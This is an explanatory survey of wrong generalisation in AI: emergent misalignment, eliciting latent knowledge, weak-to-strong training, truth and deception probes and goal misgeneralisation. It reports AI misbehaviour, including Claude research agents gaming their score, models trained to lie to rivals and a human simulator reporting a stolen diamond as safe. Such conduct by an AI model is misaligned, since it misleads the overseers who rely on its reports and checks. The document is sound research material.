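A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only on medical questions, as researchers might expect, or to give bad advice in general. Both rules fit the training examples equally well. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared narrow and general solutions of this sort and found the general solution much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

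According to the compression account of shortcuts, one possible reason is that the condition "only if the question is medical" takes extra bits to describe but doesn't improve any prediction in training, because every training question is medical. More examples of the same kind would not change that. However, the model starts out giving good advice on everything, so learning the narrow concept changes its behaviour less than learning the broad one. Which concept is easier to learn depends on how the weights produce the behaviour.

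Training a model on one input can change its output on others, because they share the same weights. Suppose a model has two weights and its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. If it is fine-tuned to raise its output on the input (1, 1) by 1, gradient descent raises each weight by 0.5, the smallest change that works. This also raises the output on (1, 0) by 0.5, although nobody meant to change it, and leaves the output on (1, −1) the same.

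Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, proved a general version of this for gradient descent on a few examples with a squared-error loss. Under some smoothness conditions, the average squared change in the model's outputs on other inputs is at least

*c* × (*γr*/*σ*)².

Here *c* is a constant, *r* is the size of the correction the examples require, and *σ* is the most that a weight change of length 1 can alter the outputs on those examples. The overlap measure *γ* is the least that a weight change of length 1, in the directions the examples use, alters the outputs on the other inputs. In the small example, *r* is 1, *σ* is 1.41 and *γ* is 0.71, so *γr*/*σ* is 0.5, which equals the change on (1, 0).

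The theorem implies that keeping the weights close to their old values does not prevent side effects, since fitting the examples already requires changing them somewhat. The theorem weakens as the number of examples grows, and Awasthi and colleagues tested it only on linear and simple non-linear models. It also doesn't explain why answers on other subjects become harmful rather than merely different.

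Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate rose and fell while they fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice. They looked for a run that fitted the financial examples at least as well as another run but gave clearly safer answers elsewhere. The differences were small and shrank as the researchers scored more answers. Usually, the better a model fitted the bad advice, the more misaligned it became.

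Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found the same pattern in five models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They trained the models on unsafe advice about one subject and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on others. Across many training settings, the two rates followed the formula

Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) ≈ *α* + *β* × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject).

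Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope *β* measures how readily the behaviour spreads. For models trained on unsafe medical advice and then asked about home repairs, the formula accounted for 97% of the variation. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual penalty on large weights mostly moved a model along the same line, so a model gave safer advice on repairs mainly when it had learned less of the unsafe medical advice.

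The choice of layers to train did change the slope. When Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the first three layers, the slope for repairs was 0.63, and when they updated only the last three, it was 0.37. If unsafe medical answers rose from 50% to 84% and unsafe advice on repairs started at 20%, a slope of 0.63 would take the repairs figure to about 42%, and a slope of 0.37 would take it to about 32%. Training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three for all ten pairs of subjects they tried.

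This makes the behaviour narrower, though still far from narrow, and does not work for every kind of behaviour. Excessive flattery spread to other subjects almost completely, whichever layers were trained. The formula also predicted unsafe advice only moderately well in a model left out of the calculation, typically accounting for about two thirds of the variation.

The state of the model before fine-tuning also matters. Misaligned models answer some questions harmfully and others normally, and Zhang and colleagues partly predicted which from the model's representation of each test question before fine-tuning. These predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless the answers were between questions. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compares copies of a model saved at different points in its original training. The same fine-tuning on insecure code made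 some copies more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction switched back and forth as the original training went on. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a first round of fine-tuning made the model generalise more broadly from a second round, even when the two rounds taught different behaviours.

### Is the broad concept a mistake?

Broad generalisation is arguably a reasonable inference from the examples. A person who read 6,000 programs with hidden flaws would also become suspicious of their author. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a similar theory, the *persona selection model*, in which language models learn to imitate many kinds of character from their original training text, and fine-tuning then favours the characters who would have written the new examples. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to write programs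 with hidden flaws. The theory explains why the effect disappeared when users asked for the flaws, and it explains the bird names just as easily.

Other results don't fit this theory so well. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from a website where readers vote on answers. Training on the most downvoted answers led to broad misalignment, but so did training on the most upvoted ones, to a lesser extent, even though a good chemistry answer gives no reason to suspect its author. Further training of any kind may undo some of a model's earlier safety training, which would explain part of the effect. It can't explain all of it, because Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model that had never had safety training, and it gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code but not after training on secure code. They caution that the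 exact rates are uncertain, because the model answered everything in code and some answers counted as both insecure and misaligned.

The results on layers are also evidence against explaining the spread of unsafe advice purely as an inference about the examples' author. The advice spread less when only the last layers could change, even though the same model saw the same examples and so had the same evidence about their author. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) mentions two accounts that don't involve characters. In the first, training on one feature also affects others that the network represents in nearly the same way. In the second, models follow instructions more readily and perceive hostile intent in the prompt.

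Broad generalisation is often useful, so breadth alone does not make a learned concept wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a study in which training a model to be truthful on some subjects made it more accurate on others. Developers who train models on reasons for good conduct rely on the same effect.

Whether the broad concept is reasonable depends on which examples are counted. "Give bad advice" fits every answer in the medical dataset, and the dataset contains no evidence that other answers should stay the same. But most of these models had earlier trained on many examples of good advice, which contradict "give bad advice" but mostly don't contradict "give bad advice on medical questions". Tülu 3's original training text very probably named the makers of other companies' models, which would likewise contradict the broad concept in its case. A learner that took all its training into account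 would therefore have good reason to prefer the narrow concept. But fine-tuning computes its loss only on the new examples, so the older ones affect the result only through the weights the model starts with.

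## What is learned when the labeller cannot check every case?

The people who fine-tuned models on bad medical advice knew that the advice was bad, but people who supply labels are often less sure. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who labels code as correct or incorrect to teach a model to tell the two apart. As long as the labels are right, they fit both the concept "the code is correct" and the concept "the engineer would judge the code correct". These concepts differ on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to find.

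This is harder to fix than an ordinary shortcut. Someone who suspects that a network relies on backgrounds can photograph a waterbird on land and label it correctly. But here the inputs that distinguish the two concepts are, by definition, the cases that the engineer gets wrong. Adding them to the training set with the engineer's labels would favour the wrong concept.

A few errors in the training set can be enough to make a learner predict the engineer's labels instead of the truth. Suppose the engineer mislabels 1% of the training cases, always in a way that a good model of the engineer would predict. In the compression account of shortcuts, a concept that follows the truth then needs about 0.08 extra bits per label to account for the errors, while one that predicts the engineer needs none. Even if the concept that predicts the engineer takes 10,000 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter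 total description after about 124,000 labels.

### The diamond in the vault

A capable system may have information that its makers lack. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training such a system to report that information. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. One part of the vault's AI, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. The AI then carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people.

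Some sequences might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To predict that picture by modelling what happened in the room, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. So the developers add a second part, the reporter, which uses that state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be certain of the answer.

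At least two reporters fit every training label, so they have the same training loss. The *direct translator* uses the predictor's state to determine what happened to the diamond and puts that into words. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. After a theft that no person could detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

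Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would reliably produce the direct translator. One side proposed a method, and the other described a conceivable case where it would fail. One proposal was to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results. Training on these labels would penalize a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that draws the best conclusions possible with human concepts, because everything the operator did was within human understanding. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

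Other proposals penalised some property of the human simulator, such as its complexity. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours, so this penalty might favour the translator. However, the human model has a fixed size, while the dictionary may grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, a definition of "diamond" in its terms could be very long.

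A more ingenious penalty relied on the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor has to work out what happens to the diamond before it can work out what the camera will show, so a reporter that waits for the final picture is suspect. Christiano and colleagues gave a counterexample in which a thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and only later decides whether to steal it. The predictor can then work out that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can work out whether it is. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either fact would be faster than an honest one.

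Later proposals met similar counterexamples. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose between stories that fit the video. These counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues wanted methods that work in the worst case because they feared that a method that works on today's systems might fail with little warning on more capable ones.

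### What the impossibility theorem proves

Friedl and colleagues formalise the problem by representing an agent's beliefs as its own model of how the variables in its environment affect one another. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer under the agent's model, given its observations. A football referee who repeats the calls of linesmen who are right 99% of the time is honest, but will sometimes be wrong. Honest and truthful answers are the same for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information to determine the answer. Rewarding such an agent for truthful answers would also reward honesty, provided someone could recognise which answers were true.

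In their main example, a weather reporter receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check an answer about temperature against the measurements. Nobody measured sunshine, so an answer about that can't be compared with the truth. The best that an evaluator can do is to give a reward of 1 if the answer equals

the value of *Y* that maximises *P*(*Y* | what the evaluator observes),

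and 0 otherwise, where *Y* is whether the sun was shining.

Suppose the evaluator assumes that dry days are sunny, and all the training reports come from a place where this is true. The reporter might learn to give its own best guess about the sun or to predict the evaluator's guess. Now it receives a report of a dry, cold day from a foggy coast. The temperature suggests that there was no sun, so the honest answer is "no". A reporter that learned to predict the evaluator's guess, which Friedl and colleagues call an *evaluation simulator*, answers "yes" because the day was dry.

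The theorem applies when the reward follows the evaluator's best guess, that guess is always right in training but wrong in some other situation, and the training method is *indifferent* between all agents that earn the highest possible reward throughout training. The method may then produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent, because both earn the highest reward on every training distribution. Perfect feedback in training does not prevent this, because it rewards both agents equally. The earlier argument about fitting concepts therefore applies to honesty too.

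If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that earns the highest reward is an evaluation simulator. For example, an evaluator who marks every foggy day as sunny never rewards the true answer on those days. Random mistakes are less harmful. An evaluator who gives the wrong mark at random 10% of the time still rewards the true answer nine times as often as the false one.

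The theorem is weaker than the word "impossibility" in the title suggests. It shows that an indifferent method may fail, but real training methods are not indifferent. Gradient descent reaches some fitting concepts much more readily than others, and it might happen to favour honest ones. Friedl and colleagues summarise their result as saying that no method using only feedback on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. This summary is too strong, because a method can use only such feedback and still have a strong inductive bias. The theorem does rule out relying on the feedback alone to choose among the fitting concepts.

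A method could also distinguish the two agents by examining how they compute their answers, since this may differ even when the answers are the same. Friedl and colleagues suggest using evidence about these internal computations as feedback. They also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which makes the problem easier than it may be in practice. The vault's predictor, for example, might have no variable that corresponds neatly to "diamond".

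*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model on feedback of varying quality, telling it how good each evaluator is, and then asking for answers fit for an ideal evaluator. This encourages the model to separate the truth from any particular evaluator's opinion. But no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the model could also fit the data by learning to answer as the best evaluator in training would.

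### Students that outperform their teachers

There is experimental evidence that a model need not copy its labeller's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human labeller with a small language model. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could do. Their measure was

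performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student trained on its labels scores 75%, and a copy of the student trained on correct labels scores 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the copy. A student that reproduced the teacher's answers exactly would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

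The students nearly always did better than their teachers. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. They usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. That task is the closest of those tested to the way developers train chatbots, so the poor result there is the most discouraging. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the teacher was only somewhat weaker, and almost nothing when it was very weak.

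Burns and colleagues improved the language results by adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few cases, the student's answers matched the correct answers more often than they matched the teacher's, although it had trained only on the teacher's labels.

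This does not contradict the theorem about learnable mistakes, because the theorem covers agents that earn the highest reward their evaluator offers, and these students did not. A student can only outperform its teacher by giving some answers that its training counts as wrong. With unlimited data and training, the ordinary loss would lead it to copy the teacher perfectly. Burns and colleagues found signs of this copying early in training. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once. Stopping at the peak would have raised the recovery on language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires the correct labels.

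Larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. A likely reason is that earlier training had given the larger students a representation in which correct answers are easy to separate and a small teacher's errors are not. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops this idea into a theory in which the teacher's labels mainly indicate which of the student's existing features the task needs.

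A result of Charikar and colleagues from 2024 shows how an inability to copy errors can help. Suppose the student's hypothesis class contains the intended concept and every average of its own members, and the student picks the member closest to the teacher's answers. Then, measured by squared error,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher.

If the teacher's error is 0.25 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15. If the student can match the teacher exactly, the disagreement is zero and the formula does not guarantee any improvement. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends this kind of bound to other losses. It also reports that a poor teacher limits the student and that too much training leads the student to overfit the weak labels.

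The student can also discover features that the teacher cannot use. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed artificial pictures in which some patches carry an easy signal, like a dog's face, and others carry a hard one, like its tail. Many pictures have both. Their simple teacher recognises only faces, so it guesses on pictures with only a tail. But it correctly labels the pictures with both, and a more capable student learns from those what tails look like. With plenty of data, the student reached almost perfect accuracy early in training, while it still disagreed with many of the teacher's labels. In their experiments, training the student until it fitted all the labels lowered its accuracy to about the teacher's level.

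The student doesn't have to be the stronger model. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) proved that a linear student with the same hypothesis class and training rule as its teacher can outperform it, even when the student fits every label the teacher provides. This happens with an intermediate number of labels, because a student with too few learns too little about the task and one with too many reproduces the teacher's errors. They cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues, which found that a student language model also eventually loses its advantage when it gets too many labels from a weaker model. The mechanisms differ, but each keeps the student from matching its teacher too closely.

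### When the teacher has learned a shortcut

A student can avoid a teacher's random errors more easily than a shortcut the teacher applies consistently. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied teachers whose training data contained such a shortcut. In their example, the task is to tell cows from camels. Most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. Let *η*_ℓ be the share of pictures that break this pattern in the teacher's labelled data, and *η*_u their share in the pictures the teacher then labels for the student.

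They proved, for a simplified regression task, that the student always outperforms the teacher when their shares of unusual pictures are equal and there are enough pictures. When the shares differ, the student may fail to improve however many pictures it gets, and its advantage tends to shrink as (*η*_u − *η*_ℓ)² grows, where *η*_u is the student's share and *η*_ℓ the teacher's. If 5% of the teacher's pictures were unusual, this quantity is 0.0025 when 10% of the student's are unusual and 0.2025 when 50% are. Giving the student a balanced collection can therefore make it perform worse, because its labels come from a teacher trained on an unbalanced one.

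Experiments with real images, including Waterbirds, supported the theory. Liu and colleagues found a partial remedy that does not require knowing which pictures are unusual. After ordinary training, they trained the student again only on the examples it was confident about, using a loss that gives less weight to labels likely to be wrong. This consistently helped across ten teacher-student pairs. But the theory assumes that the student already separates the animal from the background better than its teacher does. If both models relied on the same shortcut, the student's confidence would not help identify the wrong labels.

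This matters for human labellers because people and language models can share mistakes. Burns and colleagues admit that their students may not have learned to represent the errors of a small language model. Future models will have been trained on a great deal of text about what people believe, so they will probably represent human errors well, which could make those errors much easier to imitate. The students also benefited from human text, which already contains good answers to many of these tasks. A system with knowledge that no person has written down would lack that help.

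The method can be improved a lot when correct answers are available for scoring it. In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described a test on chat data with a teacher of 0.5 billion weights and a student of 4 billion. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in a week. Copies of Claude working as research agents then reached 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But Anthropic found that the agents had gamed the score in ways it had not anticipated, and according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement vanished in production. The agents could also test their ideas against a score that used correct labels, which nobody will have for questions that people cannot answer.

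*Trust Functions* (2026) filters the teacher's labels instead, using the teacher's internal state to predict which ones are correct. That works for a small language model, but there is no comparable record of a human labeller's internal state.

### Probes for truth and deception

People can look inside the model instead of trusting its answers. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's representations to detect a property such as whether a statement is true. A linear probe scores each input by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in its representation. The standard measure of success is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfectly reversed ranking.

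A probe also learns from finite labels, so it can learn the wrong concept. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this on Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model. They used statements that were true or false by definition, by observation, by logic or within a story, along with descriptions of right and wrong conduct. They also included two kinds of lying. In the first, the model changed its answer to a science question after a user with impressive qualifications gave a different one. In the second, the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements and a true one counted as a lie.

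Every probe scored above 0.95 in its own domain. The probes for the five ordinary kinds of truth also worked well on one another's data, but they did little better than guessing on both kinds of lying, at about 0.55. The probe trained on the dishonest-person prompts scored only about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which is worse than guessing, so its predictions there tended to be reversed. This is probably due in large part to the labels. True statements count as lies in that dataset, so a probe that learned to recognise plain truth would call true statements lies everywhere else.

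When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it worked in every domain. The representation therefore already contained a suitable direction, which training on a single domain had failed to find. The direction cannot represent truth alone, because the combined labels mark true statements as honest in most domains and as lies in one. It is closer to "the model is answering as it should", a different concept that may be more useful for catching lies.

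Ying and colleagues could predict almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer to a new domain (*R*² = 0.98) by comparing its direction with that of a probe trained on that domain. The comparison gave little weight to directions in which the new representations hardly varied, because these cannot affect the probe's ranking. The ordinary angle between the two probes' directions predicted transfer much less well (*R*² = 0.56). Both measures require labels in the new domain to train the second probe.

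Chat training seems to make flattering lies harder to detect. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 on flattering lies in the original Llama-70B, but 0.62 in its chat version. The general direction also had little influence on how the model chose its answers. Pushing the model's representation along domain-specific directions made it more confident in correct answers, while pushing it along the general direction made it slightly worse.

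Probes for deception have a similar difficulty. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, which were told either to answer honestly or to lie. The probes scored at least 0.998 on new examples of the same kind. The probe for the largest model scored 0.147 on a different kind of deception, in which the model's answer contradicted its estimated belief. The probes also failed when the model's style changed, for example when it was told to talk like a pirate, but adding four styles to the training data restored scores of about 0.98 on four other styles.

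In one check, Kumar found that the model had given the correct answer in 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, despite its instructions. The probes detected these cases as reliably as the successful lies, so they had learned something closer to "someone told the model to lie" than to "the model lied". That could still be an intention to deceive, but it could also be only the wording of the prompt.

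### Perfect aliasing

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a case in which the competing concepts can be written down exactly. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model's task is to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
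| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose someone wants a lie detector but has only examples of a model behaving honestly, so they train a truth probe on the ally cases. The secret bit and the prescribed answer are identical in all of these cases, which Jayabahu calls *perfect aliasing*. Labelling the examples by either one gives the same training set and the same probe. On rival cases the two are always opposite, so the probe's score as a detector of the prescribed answer is one minus its score as a detector of the secret bit.

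Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, for playing this game until it lied to rivals every time. The letters that stood for 0 and 1 changed from one trial to the next, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting which letter the model was about to give. At the model's last layer, a probe trained on allies scored 0.006 on rivals because it had ended up following something close to the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same representations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it.

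Aliased labels do not always have this result. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes trained only on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals. A further experiment on Llama-3.1-8B shows that ordinary testing can miss large differences between probes. Jayabahu compared a probe trained under a standard prompt with one trained under a reworded prompt. Both were right on every held-out ally case with the reworded prompt, but on the rival cases the first scored 0.986 and the second 0.080.

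The mixed probe scored perfectly, but it trained on about twice as many examples, so separating the labels may not fully explain its advantage. The bit also appeared in the prompt, so the probe may have detected a copy of it rather than anything the model had concluded. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a mixed probe could still recover it, but only from deeper layers, and no model in that version lied reliably. Pushing the rewarded Gemma's representation along the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, so the representation contained the information, but there was little evidence that the model used it there.

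Jayabahu could separate the truth from the prescribed answer only because the experiment supplied the secret bit. For questions that nobody can answer, a probe's training data does not distinguish "true" from "what people would judge true", and neither does the reporter's. The probe's one advantage is that it can express far fewer concepts than a network can. A linear probe cannot simulate human judgement, so it can pick out "what people would judge true" only if the model already represents that concept in a suitable form. Models that have learned to predict human writing may well represent it that way.

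## When does a wrong concept become a wrong goal?

A classifier that has learned the wrong concept gives wrong answers, but a machine that acts to bring about whatever the concept describes can do more damage. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued this in 2008 against a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard had suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then wiring the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that those machines would act to make people happy.

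Yudkowsky imagined a training set with pictures of smiles as positive examples and pictures of frowns, cats, boats and cars as negative ones. Both "a smile on a living person" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit those labels. Only the second covers a smiling face the size of a molecule, which nobody would think to include in the training set. A machine that had learned the second concept and was capable enough to build such faces might fill the galaxy with them.

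Hibbard had objected to an earlier version of this argument, saying that such an intelligent machine would recognise expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by tiny pictures. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he added that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one kind of neural network, when it is only a framework for separating a machine's motives from its means. Later critics pointed out that deep networks have learned very accurate models of faces.

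These replies make it likely that a capable machine would have the intended concept, but they don't show that it would act on it. If an early classifier had already fixed the machine's goal, the machine could later understand what its makers meant and still make tiny faces. So the question for an agent is which of the concepts it can represent will guide its actions.

An agent also finds a concept's errors more readily than a classifier does. Suppose the learned and intended concepts differ on 1 in 10,000 possible plans. A classifier given random plans misjudges about 0.01% of them. An agent that considers 100,000 random plans has a 99.995% chance of finding at least one on which the concepts differ. If those plans score highest under the learned concept, the agent will carry one out.

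### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of this kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They define *goal misgeneralisation* as a failure in which an agent in a new environment still acts capably but earns little reward, apparently because it is pursuing something other than the reward it was trained on. An agent that gets stuck or falls into a pit shows a failure of capability instead.

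Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. They trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

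"Get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned the same reward in training. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a similar experiment, a mouse trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze still headed for that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. A little variety did not help as much here, and the mouse kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region in training.

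Even "get to the end" was an imprecise description. The training method used an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave high estimates at the end of a level, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "reach the wall".

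In the experiment with keys and chests, an agent collected keys in a maze and used each one to open a chest. Only opening chests earned reward. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and the test had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

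Here the proxy goal was a step towards the intended one. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent trying to collect keys and an agent trying to open chests both need all three keys, so they behave almost alike. With 10 keys and 3 chests, seven keys are useless for opening chests, so the agents behave differently. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which tests a training method against this problem, uses these key and chest counts to separate levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour from levels where they mostly do not.

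*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. In one example, an assistant learns to book flights for Alice from two of her past choices. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of its price, number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3. Both times she chose the only non-stop flight, and the weights 1, −5 and 2 explain those choices equally well.

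Suppose Alice can choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight with a price of 4 and a night flight with a price of 9. Her own weights give them scores of −4 and −12, but the other weights give them 4 and 11. An assistant that had learned the other weights would competently maximize the score and book the night flight, which she likes less.

### Shortcuts, proxy goals and wrong rewards

Proxy goals and shortcuts have the same origin. Both are unintended concepts that fit the training data and show up only on inputs that distinguish them from the intended concept. Shah and colleagues count the pneumonia network that recognised hospitals as a case of goal misgeneralisation, with "detect the hospital" as its goal. This stretches the word "goal", because a classifier gives one answer and stops, so saying it has the goal of detecting the hospital adds nothing to saying it detects the hospital.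 Langosco and colleagues more carefully note that skill and goal are hard to separate in supervised learning, whereas an agent's skill is roughly its knowledge of how the environment works, and its goal is what it uses that knowledge for.

An agent that keeps its skills but pursues a wrong goal can do worse than one that loses its skills. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a second player often showed it the right order, and the agent learned to follow that player. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which usually brings no penalty. When they replaced the guide with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and scored far below an agent moving at random, even though it could observe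 the penalties it was receiving.

Agents also change their surroundings, so they can create the inputs that distinguish a wrong concept from the right one. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields protected it from the monsters but earned no reward. Training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. When the game was lengthened to 200 steps and nothing else was changed, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed and collected fewer apples as a result.

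A similar experiment rewarded an agent for cutting down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was bad at cutting, "cut as many as possible" and "cut sustainably" both required more cutting. Once it became good at cutting, it usually destroyed the whole forest and then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned restraint.

*Reward misspecification*, a third kind of failure, can look the same from outside. The reward itself is wrong, so the agent earns a high score for doing something unintended. Yudkowsky's argument included this case too. While it was weak, a machine that sought human smiles could get them only by pleasing people. Even if its concept of a smile was perfect, it might one day find it easier to force faces into smiles than to make people happy.

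| | Shortcut in a classifier | Goal misgeneralisation | Misspecified reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | An X-ray network recognises the hospital | An agent runs past the coin | A machine forces people to smile |
| Labels or rewards in training | Correct | Correct | Reward the wrong thing |
| Score on new cases, by the training measure | Low | Low | High |
| Effect of the error | Wrong answers | Skilled action towards the wrong end | Skilled action towards the wrong end |

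The third row gives a test that Langosco and colleagues state in a footnote. An agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly on its own training reward. Applying the test requires knowing what reward the behaviour would have received, which can be unclear for language models. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps it had trained mostly on harmless questions and learned "be informative", which would be goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded the shoplifting advice, in which case the reward was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters would have disagreed about such answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a wrong reward and a misgeneralised goal can occur in the same system.

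### Does the word "goal" add anything?

A sceptic could say that the CoinRun agent just moves right, and that calling this a goal makes the behaviour sound more purposeful than it is. Shah and colleagues partly agree, since their definition requires only that an agent's behaviour amounts to performing some task well, not that the agent represents a goal internally or wants anything. That leaves the practical question of whether describing an agent by its goal predicts its behaviour better than describing its habits does.

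Langosco and colleagues turned this question into a calculation. They computed how probable a given path through a grid would be if the mover were heading for some square, and how probable if it were following a fixed rule about what to do when it faces a wall, an empty square and so on. From these they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading efficiently to the wrong square were goal-directed, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. A script produced these paths, so the results show that the definition can separate the two cases, but not that trained agents have goals. The method also becomes impractical in large environments.

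*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides better evidence, from trained agents. The agents moved through small mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and a small penalty for every other step. Three colours and four shapes made 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies of them again on a red or black goal, which produced 96 more agents.

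They put all 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. With one extra colour and two extra shapes, there were 24 objects and therefore 276 pairs, and each agent met each pair 100 times. Training had not rewarded any particular choice between two such objects, so the agents could have chosen erratically. Brown and Young tested whether a single score per object could account for an agent's choices, using the formula

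probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

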